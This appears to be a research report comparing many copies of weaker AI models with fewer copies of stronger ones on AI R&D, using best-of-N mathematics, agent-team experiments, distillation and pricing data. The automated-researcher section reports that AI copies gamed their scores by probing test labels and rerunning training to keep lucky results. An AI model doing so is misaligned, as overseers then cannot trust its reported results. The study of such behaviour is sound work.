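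Even on work that is easy to check, a weaker model may run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. More robots of the same height would clear the low branches sooner but reach no higher. According to the online version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. The evidence very loosely suggests that agents in March 2026 could improve a program by about as much as a month of professional work before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software. Newer models may reach further, but if each model has such a limit, B's extra copies will mostly help it reach its limit sooner.

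### Quality beyond the best humans

All of these estimates of quality come from comparisons between people. If A's model becomes better than any human researcher, the exchange rate will depend on whether further gains in ability still speed up research as much as they do among people.

Greenblatt expects the gains to continue for a while, because the best researchers at AI companies get much more out of their experiments than the median ones. But six orders of magnitude of effective compute would take a model about 6 standard deviations beyond the best human, which is further than the distance from the median to the best. He considers it plausible that returns fall sharply a little beyond the human range.

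Kokotajlo and Lifland are more confident. They guess that AI systems could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. They argue that a population of a thousand or a million Earths would probably include someone with about ten times better taste, and that minds in general could vary far more than human ones. At some point AI systems might make discoveries that humans would never have made, and then no number of human-level copies would match them. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit they don't know how to handle this case.

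Go and chess show that AI systems can become far more skilled than any human. These games are weaker evidence about research, because a Go program can play millions of practice games quickly, while an AI researcher has to wait for experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model in which the returns to greater intelligence depend on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If waiting for experiments is the bottleneck, a smarter AI helps mainly by needing fewer of them.

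Returns might even increase above the human range. The first mind to surpass all others would easily find many ideas that nobody else could have had, so those ideas would still be available. Davidson found this argument interesting and suggested testing it on people. If it is right, the step from the tenth-best researcher to the best should be worth more than an equal step lower down. The AI Futures survey showed no such rise near the top, which supports chaining equal steps up to the best human, but the survey relied on guesses from 12 people and could easily have missed a rise.

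## Many cheap attempts against few strong ones in tests of current models

Most estimates of how many weaker AI researchers it takes to match a stronger one are guesses, but experiments with current models can measure parts of this trade-off. The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is best-of-N, which means making N independent attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one. For example, a developer that wants a faster GPU kernel (a small program that does one calculation on the chip) can have 100 copies each write one, time them all and use the fastest.

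Picking the best of many attempts needs a verifier, a test or program that scores an attempt reliably without human judgement. For a kernel, a program can check the output and measure the running time. Research plans have no comparable test, and AI models are not yet good at picking the plans that experts prefer. A developer that can't tell which of 100 plans is best has to pick more or less at random, so on average the chosen plan is no better than one written by a single copy.

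### The mathematics of best-of-N

Suppose the scores of one model's attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N attempts should land near the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. Far from the middle of a bell curve, the share of attempts more than u standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u² ÷ 2). Setting this equal to 1 ÷ N gives u = √(2 ln N), so

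expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula to compare ways of running AI agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The formula gives values that are somewhat too high, so they also calculate exact ones.

| Attempts | Best attempt, in standard deviations above the mean | Value from √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
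| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

The second hundred attempts add only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Now suppose a better model costs c times as much per attempt. A budget that buys N cheap attempts buys N ÷ c expensive ones, and the expensive model wins if

μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln(N ÷ c)) > μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln N)

where μ₂ and σ₂ belong to the expensive model and μ₁ and σ₁ to the cheap one.

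For example, B's model might average 50 points on a task and A's 62, both with a standard deviation of 10. Each attempt by A's model costs ten times as much. Using the exact values, 100 attempts by B's model have an expected best score of 75.1, and ten attempts by A's model have an expected best score of 77.4. A wins narrowly because its model averages 12 points more than B's, and it needs a lead of 9.7 to make up for having fewer attempts.

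If both developers had ten times the budget, A would need a lead of only 7.3 points, because B's additional attempts would add little. A also depends on variation in its model's scores. At the original budget, if their standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, A's best score in ten attempts would fall to 69.7 and B would win.

The same mathematics gives the number of attempts a weaker model needs for its best one to match a better model's average attempt.

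| Lead of the better model | Attempts the weaker model needs |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 27 |
| 3 standard deviations | about 450 |
| 4 standard deviations | about 20,000 |

These standard deviations measure how much one model's results vary between attempts at the same task, so they can't be compared with standard deviations between human researchers. The larger numbers also depend on the bell curve holding for very rare successes, which is doubtful because most tasks have a level of performance that a weak model can't exceed by luck.

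### Imperfect verifiers

Many scores in research are only rough guides. A small experiment may suggest that a training method works when it would fail in a large model. If r is the correlation between the score and what the developer really wants, and both follow bell curves, the attempt with the highest score has an expected true quality of

μ + r × σ√(2 ln N)

If a verifier's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the attempts, the best-scoring of 100 attempts will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the average attempt. With a perfect verifier, six attempts would be enough to get the same result.

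A higher average helps just as much when the verifier is poor. In the example of A and B, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the lead A needs from 9.7 points to 4.8. With no verifier, any lead is enough. B's strategy therefore depends on good verifiers much more than A's does.

### Tasks that an attempt either solves or fails

On some tasks there is no score to improve, and an attempt either succeeds or fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, show that a developer with a large enough fixed budget should repeat whichever kind of attempt has the highest value of

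−ln(1 − p) ÷ cost per attempt

Suppose a cheap attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 10 percent of the time, while an expensive one costs $1 and succeeds half the time. With $2, a developer can make 20 cheap attempts, for an 88 percent chance of at least one success, or two expensive ones, for a 75 percent chance. But if the cheap attempt succeeds only 5 percent of the time, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance, and the two expensive attempts are the better choice.

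The chance of success also varies between problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. According to Dong and Shigida, the logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of attempts, especially in coding and formal proofs, where a program can check the answer. Suppose one attempt solves 10 percent of problems and every tenfold increase in attempts halves the logarithm of coverage. Coverage would be 32 percent with 10 attempts, 56 percent with 100 and 75 percent with 1,000. More attempts can therefore keep helping for a long time, but each of these steps takes ten times as many extra attempts as the one before.

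### Ten small teams against a hundred lone agents

Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N on 12 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Several tasks were real AI research work, such as writing GPU kernels, training a classifier and spreading a model's work evenly across chips. Others involved formal proofs, structural design and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task.

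The experiments used a budget of 100 agents in different ways. One was to run all 100 separately and keep the best result. Another was to run ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Each team had no manager, but its members shared a forum where they could post what had worked and what had failed. The table gives the best scores on seven of the tasks.

| Task | 100 lone agents | Ten teams of ten |
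|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Graph classifier | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Attention kernel | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Balancing work across chips | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Advert placement | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Decoding kernel | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. They nearly tripled the score on the formal proofs, and without that task the average gain is 12 percent.

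On the graph classifier task, the teams won with a tenth as many attempts because their average score was much higher. A team averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5), while a lone agent averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8). From these figures, the exact version of the formula predicts a best score of 92.1 for the teams and 81.7 for the lone agents, close to the measured 95.1 and 81.5. The formula correctly predicted the winning side on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did worst where many runs failed outright or where scores clustered just below a ceiling.

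The result shows that B can use some of its extra copies to make each attempt better, but it is not a direct comparison of quality with number, because both sides used the same model and the same number of copies. A team of ten also usually beat the best of ten lone agents, which suggests that the team did better because its members shared discoveries.

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also put all 100 agents into one team. That team did 8 to 30 percent worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks, and worse than the best of 100 lone agents on two of them. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. This comparison of team sizes is close to the test that Trammell proposed. Wang and colleagues think large teams lose variety because the agents copy each other. In one team of nine, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes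 after it appeared on the forum.

The decline is uncertain because only one or two teams ran at each of the largest sizes. The forum also listed only the newest posts and unread ones for these teams, so a better forum might raise the limit.

Small teams did worse when one agent assigned the work and the others could communicate only with that agent. On three tasks, these teams scored below both the ordinary teams and the lone agents, partly because workers had to wait for instructions. This is a reason for caution if a developer plans to have a few excellent copies direct many weaker ones, although the manager here was no more capable than the workers.

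The evidence for the small teams also has limits. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the score for "the best of ten teams" comes from essentially one set of ten. Wang and colleagues used only one software framework, and every task had a verifier. They note that without a verifier, choosing the best team would be a separate problem.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A developer can also let each copy work for longer. On the graph classifier, Wang and colleagues found that lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two agents working for six hours each averaged 57.6 with the same total agent time. A second attempt therefore raised the average score far more than six additional hours did. However, all the agents had been told they had 12 hours, and they might have worked differently with a shorter deadline.

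Dong and Shigida found something similar on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site that checks answers automatically. With budgets of up to $2 per problem, they compared repeated one-step answers with an agent that could write code, run it and fix mistakes, and with three shorter agent runs that each got a third of the money. The one-step answers solved more problems than either agent method at every budget, and more per call to the model.

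The agents often spent their budget on small changes to an approach that could not work. They also became more expensive as they went on. In the case Dong and Shigida examined most closely, the cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because the agent had to process a growing history. But competition problems are self-contained, and a good solution can fit in one answer. An agent that has to navigate a large codebase or wait for a training run cannot work in one step.

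Both sides used the same model in this test as well. It favours B only in the sense that separate attempts, each needing little computation, were a good way to use computing power. It doesn't show that a weaker model can beat a better one.

### A cheap model against a better one

The most direct test of many cheap attempts against few strong ones compares different models at the same price. Wang and colleagues compared their Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. At the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better than Sol on four of eight tasks.

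On the formal proofs, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But for the same money, eight Qwen teams reached a best score of 52.0, while five Sol agents reached 47.9. Sol's results were good but similar each time, so running it again added little. Sol stayed ahead on two tasks where its average was much higher, and on the attention kernel, where its results varied more and one run scored 20.2. It also won at balancing work across chips, by 0.78 to 0.77.

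The result depends on how each model's use is priced. Wang and colleagues charged Qwen for its time on their chips, and Sol for its tokens at OpenAI's list prices. If Qwen is also charged by the token, its total rises to six tasks out of eight. But a developer running its own model doesn't pay list prices, which may include a profit.

The Qwen agents also had an advantage in this comparison because they shared a forum, while the Sol agents all worked alone. A could give its copies a forum too, and they might then improve as much as Qwen's did. The cheap model looks much weaker without teams. On the graph classifier, the best of 100 lone Qwen agents scored 81.5, while a single Sol agent averaged 83.0 for less than a tenth of the price.

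A better model made a large difference on the browser task, which is scored from 0 to 16. The best of 100 lone Qwen agents scored 6 and the best of ten Qwen teams scored 7. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, both lone agents and teams reached 16. In general, DeepSeek's teams had a smaller advantage over its lone agents than Qwen's did, because single DeepSeek agents already did well on several tasks.

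Many weak attempts did much worse in a test without a verifier. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Copies of the smaller model voted on the answer, debated it, revised their own work or combined each other's proposals, but they scored below 53 percent in every set-up. The larger model scored 64.3 percent in a single attempt, which used less computing power than the smaller model's most elaborate set-ups.

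Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. If 30 of 100 copies get a question right and 50 give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong answer, but a verifier would still find the 30 right ones. Extra copies also help less when they make the same mistake, and on knowledge questions a small model may not have learned the answer.

Wunderlich and colleagues also mixed the two models, with some copies proposing and revising answers and one final copy combining them.

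| Model that proposes | Model that combines | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 51.2 percent |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 52.9 percent |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 69.6 percent |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 71.4 percent |

Using a better model for the final step barely helped when the proposals were poor. Adding small models could also lower the score. Three large and two small proposers scored 67.5 percent, while a simpler set-up with only three large ones scored 70.1 percent. These results count against having A-quality copies choose among B-quality ideas. A strong copy might do better with a verifier, because it could then identify the occasional good idea with certainty.

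The models dated from 2024, did not use long reasoning, and ran in a compressed form that may have harmed the smaller one more. Wunderlich and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models with many attempts beat larger ones. The gap of at least 11 points is well beyond the sampling error of about 3 points, but it may be smaller or larger for current models.

### When dividing a budget helps

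Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when many agents should beat one agent with the same total budget. In their main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and vote, without a verifier. An agent's edge is how far it does better than guessing:

edge = 2 × (chance of a right answer) − 1

An agent that is right 51 percent of the time has an edge of 0.02. Its edge grows in proportion to its computing power raised to the exponent β. If β is 0.2, ten times the computing power makes the edge about 1.6 times as large.

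Voting increases the edge too. If three agents with a small edge answer independently, their majority has 1.5 times the edge, so three agents who are each right 51 percent of the time are together right 51.5 percent of the time. Three such groups can then vote on their answers, which multiplies the edge by 1.5 again. With 27 agents there are three rounds, and the edge grows by 1.5³, or about 3.4 times. In general, it grows as the number of agents to the power s, where

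s = ln(gain per round) ÷ ln(group size)

For groups of three, s is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3), or about 0.37.

If N agents share a fixed budget, each gets only 1 ÷ N of it, which divides its edge by N^β. Voting multiplies the edge by N^s. The combined result is

edge of the group = edge of one agent with the whole budget × N^(s − β)

Dividing the budget therefore helps only if s > β. If β is 0.2, 27 agents that split the budget have about 1.7 times the edge of one agent that uses all of it. If β is 0.5, they have 0.65 times its edge, so the developer does better by giving the whole budget to one agent.

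If all three agents in a group give the same answer half the time because they share an error or an insight, the gain per round falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and s falls to 0.2. Poor communication can reduce the gain further. If more than a third of the edge is lost each time the agents pass on their answers, the gain per round falls below 1. Each round of voting then brings the group closer to random guessing, however many agents it has, which is the "phase transition" in the paper's title.

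The condition is useful because a developer could measure β and s on a small scale before allocating its chips. But β describes the effect of giving the same model more computing power to think, so it doesn't directly measure the value of A's better model. The theory also applies only while the edge is small, and Liu and colleagues tested it in simulations built on their own assumptions.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per trial. The number of turns grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power 1.724, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. One type of team used 44.3 turns on average, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. Spread evenly, 4,800 tokens would give that team about 110 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. Kim and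 colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

That limit may have little relevance to a large AI developer, because 4,800 tokens is a very small budget. Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own 12 hours, so adding agents didn't reduce the time each one had, and teams of ten did well.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them, as cited in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026). This seems to contradict what Wang and colleagues found about managers, but the situations are different. If ten agents each write one part of a program, a single mistake can spoil the whole program, as in Kremer's O-ring model. If each part has a 95 percent chance of being correct, a coordinator that catches three-quarters of the mistakes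 raises the chance of a flawless program from 60 to 88 percent. In best-of-N, each agent tries the whole task and a verifier discards the failures, so a coordinator has less to catch.

### Automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic come closer to real research. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future problem in which humans have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic published a summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, in April 2026. The copies ran their own experiments and shared results and code. They tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

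gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine copies recovered 0.97 of it within five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

The copies did much better when each started with a different research direction. Otherwise they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results count, research may need diversity more than taste. Their experiment supports this for problems where results can be scored, at least when each copy is already a capable researcher. It doesn't show that a larger number of weaker ones would have succeeded.

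Some copies also found ways to cheat. They changed the answer to a single test question to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label, or repeated a training run from many random starting points and kept the luckiest run. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring attempt even if it exploits a flaw in the verifier, and more attempts make it more likely that one will find such a flaw.

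The researchers then tried one of the best methods in a more realistic setting, using it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. Even so, its high score on small models was a poor predictor of its value in production.

The second study had better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The copies designed training methods for small models and tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid an additional benchmark from them. The best-scoring method for each problem also improved results on the hidden benchmark.

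Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the human ideas on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best AI method closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

The AI did better partly because it made more attempts. Its result on each problem was the best of about 150 methods, while people contributed only about four ideas per problem and could not test and revise them. Even if all the methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1 above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI figure is biased upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

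The same weakness was more obvious in their check for cheating, which flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. Of those, 26 involved rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scores 72 percent. A slightly weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one if it can make many attempts and measure the results. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that measured the final result, so the true gap between its version and the released one may be larger.

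The two studies show that parallel copies can work well on research with a score. Neither compared a few copies of a better model with many copies of a much weaker one on the same problem, so they don't show how much weaker the copies could be and still do well. On research without a score, such as the questions Kirgis and colleagues set, even a capable model failed.

### When number wins

Making many attempts with a weaker model works best when the model already succeeds occasionally and a reliable, easy-to-run test can find the successes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will probably produce at least one, but more attempts won't help if the model never succeeds.

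A very small chance of success is hard to measure. Epoch AI ran models with a fixed budget on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the weaker models solved none. This suggests that the hardest problems require a better model, but two successes are too few to be sure, since a model with Astra's 3 percent success rate would fail on all 68 problems about 13 percent of the time. The result also doesn't show whether the weaker models would need ten times the budget, a million times the budget, or an ability they don't have.

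Testing also adds to the cost. In Wang and colleagues' kernel tasks, each agent had its own H100 chip for testing, so a team of 100 needed 100 H100s to test the kernels but only 40 newer H200 chips to run the agents. The price comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out the testing chips. Including them would have made the comparison more favorable to Sol, which used far fewer agents.

Expensive experiments make A's model cheaper relative to B's. Suppose one attempt costs $10 with B's model and $100 with A's. With $30,000 each, B can make 3,000 attempts and A 300, so A's attempts must be about 0.7 standard deviations better on average for A to win. If every attempt also needs a $200 experiment, the costs rise to $210 and $300. B can then make 142 attempts and A 100, so A's attempts need to be only about 0.1 standard deviations better on average.

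Tests in AI research range from timing a kernel, which takes seconds, to training a very large model, which takes months. B can try thousands of kernels and keep the best one, but it can't train thousands of large models to compare their designs. It has to choose a design for its next large model based on smaller experiments, and choosing well may matter more than the number of designs its copies can propose.

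## Running the largest model or smaller distilled ones

Most leading AI companies have a range of models, so each company can choose between running a few copies of a strong model and many copies of a weaker one. It can also use its largest model to train the smaller ones, which narrows the gap in capability between them.

### What a copy of each size costs

At two operations per active parameter per token, the computing power a task needs is

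operations per task = 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Suppose a developer's chips can do a million trillion operations a second, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second.

| Active parameters | Operations per token | Operations per second for one copy | Copies on the same chips |
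|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 800 billion | 40 trillion | 25,000 |
| 40 billion | 80 billion | 4 trillion | 250,000 |

The smaller model can run ten times as many copies, but they do ten times as much work only if the smaller model uses as many tokens per task as the larger one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) make that assumption in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* when they compare models of different sizes on equal budgets. If the smaller model needs three times as many tokens, because it solves tasks less directly and makes more mistakes, its copies do only about 3.3 times as much work.

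OpenAI's prices suggest that this effect is large. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 2.5 times the price of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that an average task in the index cost $3.26 with Astra and $1.99 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost only 1.6 times as much per task, so it evidently used fewer tokens.

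### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model reads text and predicts each next token. Suppose the text includes the sentence "the run failed because the learning rate was too high". When the model predicts the last word, training penalises it for any probability it gives to words other than "high", even "large", which would also have made sense.

In distillation, a large teacher model and a smaller student model process the same text, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

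| Next word | Ordinary target | Teacher's prediction | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 100 percent | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| large | 0 | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| low | 0 | 5 percent | 20 percent |

The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss. For distillation it is

loss = −(sum over all words of teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

In the example, the loss is 0.73, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next token. From this one sentence the student learns that "large" is a reasonable alternative and "low" is unlikely, which ordinary training would take many sentences to teach.

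In distillation, the teacher's predictions can take more computing power than training the student. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a student with 40 billion parameters needs 240 billion operations for each token it learns from. A teacher with 400 billion parameters needs 800 billion operations to make its prediction for that token. Distillation then takes over four times as much computing power as training the student on the same text without a teacher, unless the developer stores the predictions and uses them for several students.

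Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this is worth the cost. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In simplified form, they found that

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation error

The imitation error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but it grows as the teacher gets better. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a developer can save computing power by choosing a smaller teacher with the same loss.

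Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A company that has already trained a large model meets the first condition. But with enough text and computing power, ordinary training produces a model of the same size that is at least as good. Distillation therefore gets a company a good small model sooner, though it doesn't remove the limits of a small model.

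The experiments measured how well students predict web text, so they don't show how much research ability survives distillation. A small student probably loses rare knowledge first, because it has fewer parameters to store it. The student also inherits the teacher's biases, even if its training text has none, so the two models may share blind spots. This is a problem for a developer that runs both to get independent opinions.

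Developers can also distil a model by training a student model on text the original, or teacher, writes. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with the wrong final answer, and the student trains on the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stronger model is always the better teacher. For the same computing power, they could get one solution from a 27-billion-parameter model or three from a 9-billion-parameter model. On difficult mathematics problems, the smaller model's solutions reached the right answer on up to 11 percent more problems, and a student trained on them did about 6 percent better. More of the smaller model's solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which checking final answers could not detect. The models are old and the problems had known answers, so the result may not extend to research.

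### Training for longer or thinking for longer

A developer pays for a model twice, once to train it and again whenever it runs:

total operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

A common rule of thumb is that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. If the model with 400 billion parameters uses all of them for every token, the rule implies training on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 19 trillion trillion operations. The 25,000 copies in the earlier example would perform that many operations in 222 days. If the developer runs them for longer than that, running the model will take more compute than training it did.

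That is a reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, which researchers call overtraining. A model with 40 billion parameters that trains on the same 8 trillion tokens sees 200 tokens per parameter. It needs a tenth of the larger model's computing power both to train and to run, but it won't be as good. In the scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues use for ordinary training, one part of a model's loss depends on its size and another on the amount of text. More text reduces only the second part, so the gains from overtraining eventually run out.

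How far a developer should shrink its model depends on how much extra training compute it takes to reduce the running compute. Suppose that doubling the training compute halves the running compute with no loss of quality. A developer that plans to use 100 units for training and 900 for running could then use 300 for each and get the same work from 600 units instead of 1,000. Under this assumption, the total is lowest when the two are equal. In practice, halving the running compute takes a larger proportional increase in training compute as the model shrinks. A developer that replaces its models every few months also has less time to make up for the extra training compute.

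Letting a small model think longer can also improve it. If the model with 40 billion parameters writes ten times as many tokens before answering, it uses as much computing power as the larger model. The developer can choose how long the model thinks for each task, but has to fix its size before training. However, the model writes its tokens one after another, so unless it generates them ten times as fast as the larger model, it takes longer to answer and loses serial speed.

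Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) directly compares larger and smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range. The three models, from most to least capable, were Sol, Terra and Luna, and users could set how long each one thought. For every Terra setting, either Luna or Sol had a setting that scored higher for no more money or matched its score for less. A developer might therefore do well with just one large and one small model, though this evidence comes from a single range of models on one set of tests.

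Longer thinking may also help less with research judgement than with exams and coding. On the *TASTE* benchmark, only Claude Fable 5 consistently got better at recognising good research proposals when it thought for longer.

### The gap between Astra and Sol

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, in coding, computer use and professional work. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, at $2 per million read and $10 per million written. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs a hundredth as much as Astra.

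The table combines OpenAI's own results, taken from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, with independent tests by Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Tested by | Astra's lead over Sol | Sol's cost per task compared with Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | OpenAI | none | about a fifth |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | OpenAI | 2.1 points | about a seventh |
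| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 1 point | 22 percent |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 2 points | not given |

The independent results largely support OpenAI's claim. All of Astra's listed prices are at least five times Sol's, so Sol would have cost at most $0.65 per Intelligence Index task if it had used as many tokens as Astra. It cost $0.72, so it used somewhat more.

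A developer can make four or five attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra. On a task with a reliable verifier, Astra is the better buy only if its average is at least about one standard deviation better than Sol's, and a lead of one or two points is probably smaller than that.

None of this shows that Sol is nearly as good at research. The closest test is Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific work with software tools. Sol scored more than twice as high as the previous Sol and cost $5.47 per task, compared with $23.80 for Astra, but Astra still led with 68.1 percent. No independent test seems to have compared the two on research that takes days or weeks, where small differences in judgement have more time to add up. Token prices can also be misleading. Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's, yet in Kanke's *rTaste* a single Luna produced far fewer good experiments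 per dollar than Sol.

The gap between the large and small models also changes quickly. OpenAI released new versions of both in November. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, but GPT-6.2 Astra already scored about five points higher. Sol had taken about ten weeks to catch up with the September version of Astra.

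A developer could therefore wait ten weeks and get roughly the same ability for about a seventh of the price. The leading models' TasteVal scores for research taste have been doubling about every three months, so being ten weeks behind would lower taste by a factor of about 1.7. The lower price would buy 6.7 times as many copies. With a parallelization exponent of 0.3, which suits a developer that adds copies but no chips for experiments, those copies would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.8. On these figures the two options are nearly equal, and a slightly different exponent could favor either one. The comparison is rough because it treats taste as if it were pace and because the prices may include different profits. It's also impossible to tell from OpenAI's prices how large its models are or whether it distilled Sol from Astra.

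### Using large and small models together

A developer can have a large model choose the experiments and review the results while smaller ones write the code and run the tests. Greenblatt expects many cheaper and faster copies to run alongside the best model, partly because some work gains more from parallel effort than from extra intelligence. In the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, he adds that a developer can do several training runs to produce models suited to different work.

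A mix of large and small models can also come close to matching a system that is both fast and clever. A large, slow model might spend an hour deciding what to test, and a small, fast one might then write and debug the code in minutes. The large model's slowness matters little if most of the steps that must be done one after another are in the debugging.

TasteVal gives some evidence that a stronger model can improve research by choosing experiments for a weaker one to code. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the coding, and the score nearly tripled when the stronger Opus 5.5 chose the experiments instead of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is a capable model, and a much weaker one might have failed to carry out the plans.

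In Kremer's O-ring theory, the best workers belong at the end of the process. Wunderlich and colleagues' tests suggest that an AI developer also needs its best copies at the start, since a reviewer good enough to reject bad ideas still can't choose a good one that nobody proposed.

The main objection to mixed fleets is that the large model's reviews become the bottleneck. Suppose a project needs a million tokens of written work. Astra either writes all of it or writes a 20,000-token plan, leaves the work to a cheaper model and reads the result once. The costs below use OpenAI's September prices and ignore everything else the models have to read.

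| Who does the work | Cost of the work | Astra's plan | Astra's review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | $50.00 | none | none | $50.00 |
| Sol | $10.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $21.00 |
| Luna | $0.50 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $11.50 |

Both mixtures are much cheaper than Astra alone. Replacing Sol with Luna cuts the cost of the work by 95 percent but the cost of the whole project by only 45 percent, because the review costs the same either way. If half of Luna's attempts fail the review and Luna has to start again, the average cost rises to $22, slightly more than using Sol if Sol succeeds the first time. The cheapest model is not always the best value, because each failed attempt adds the cost of another review.

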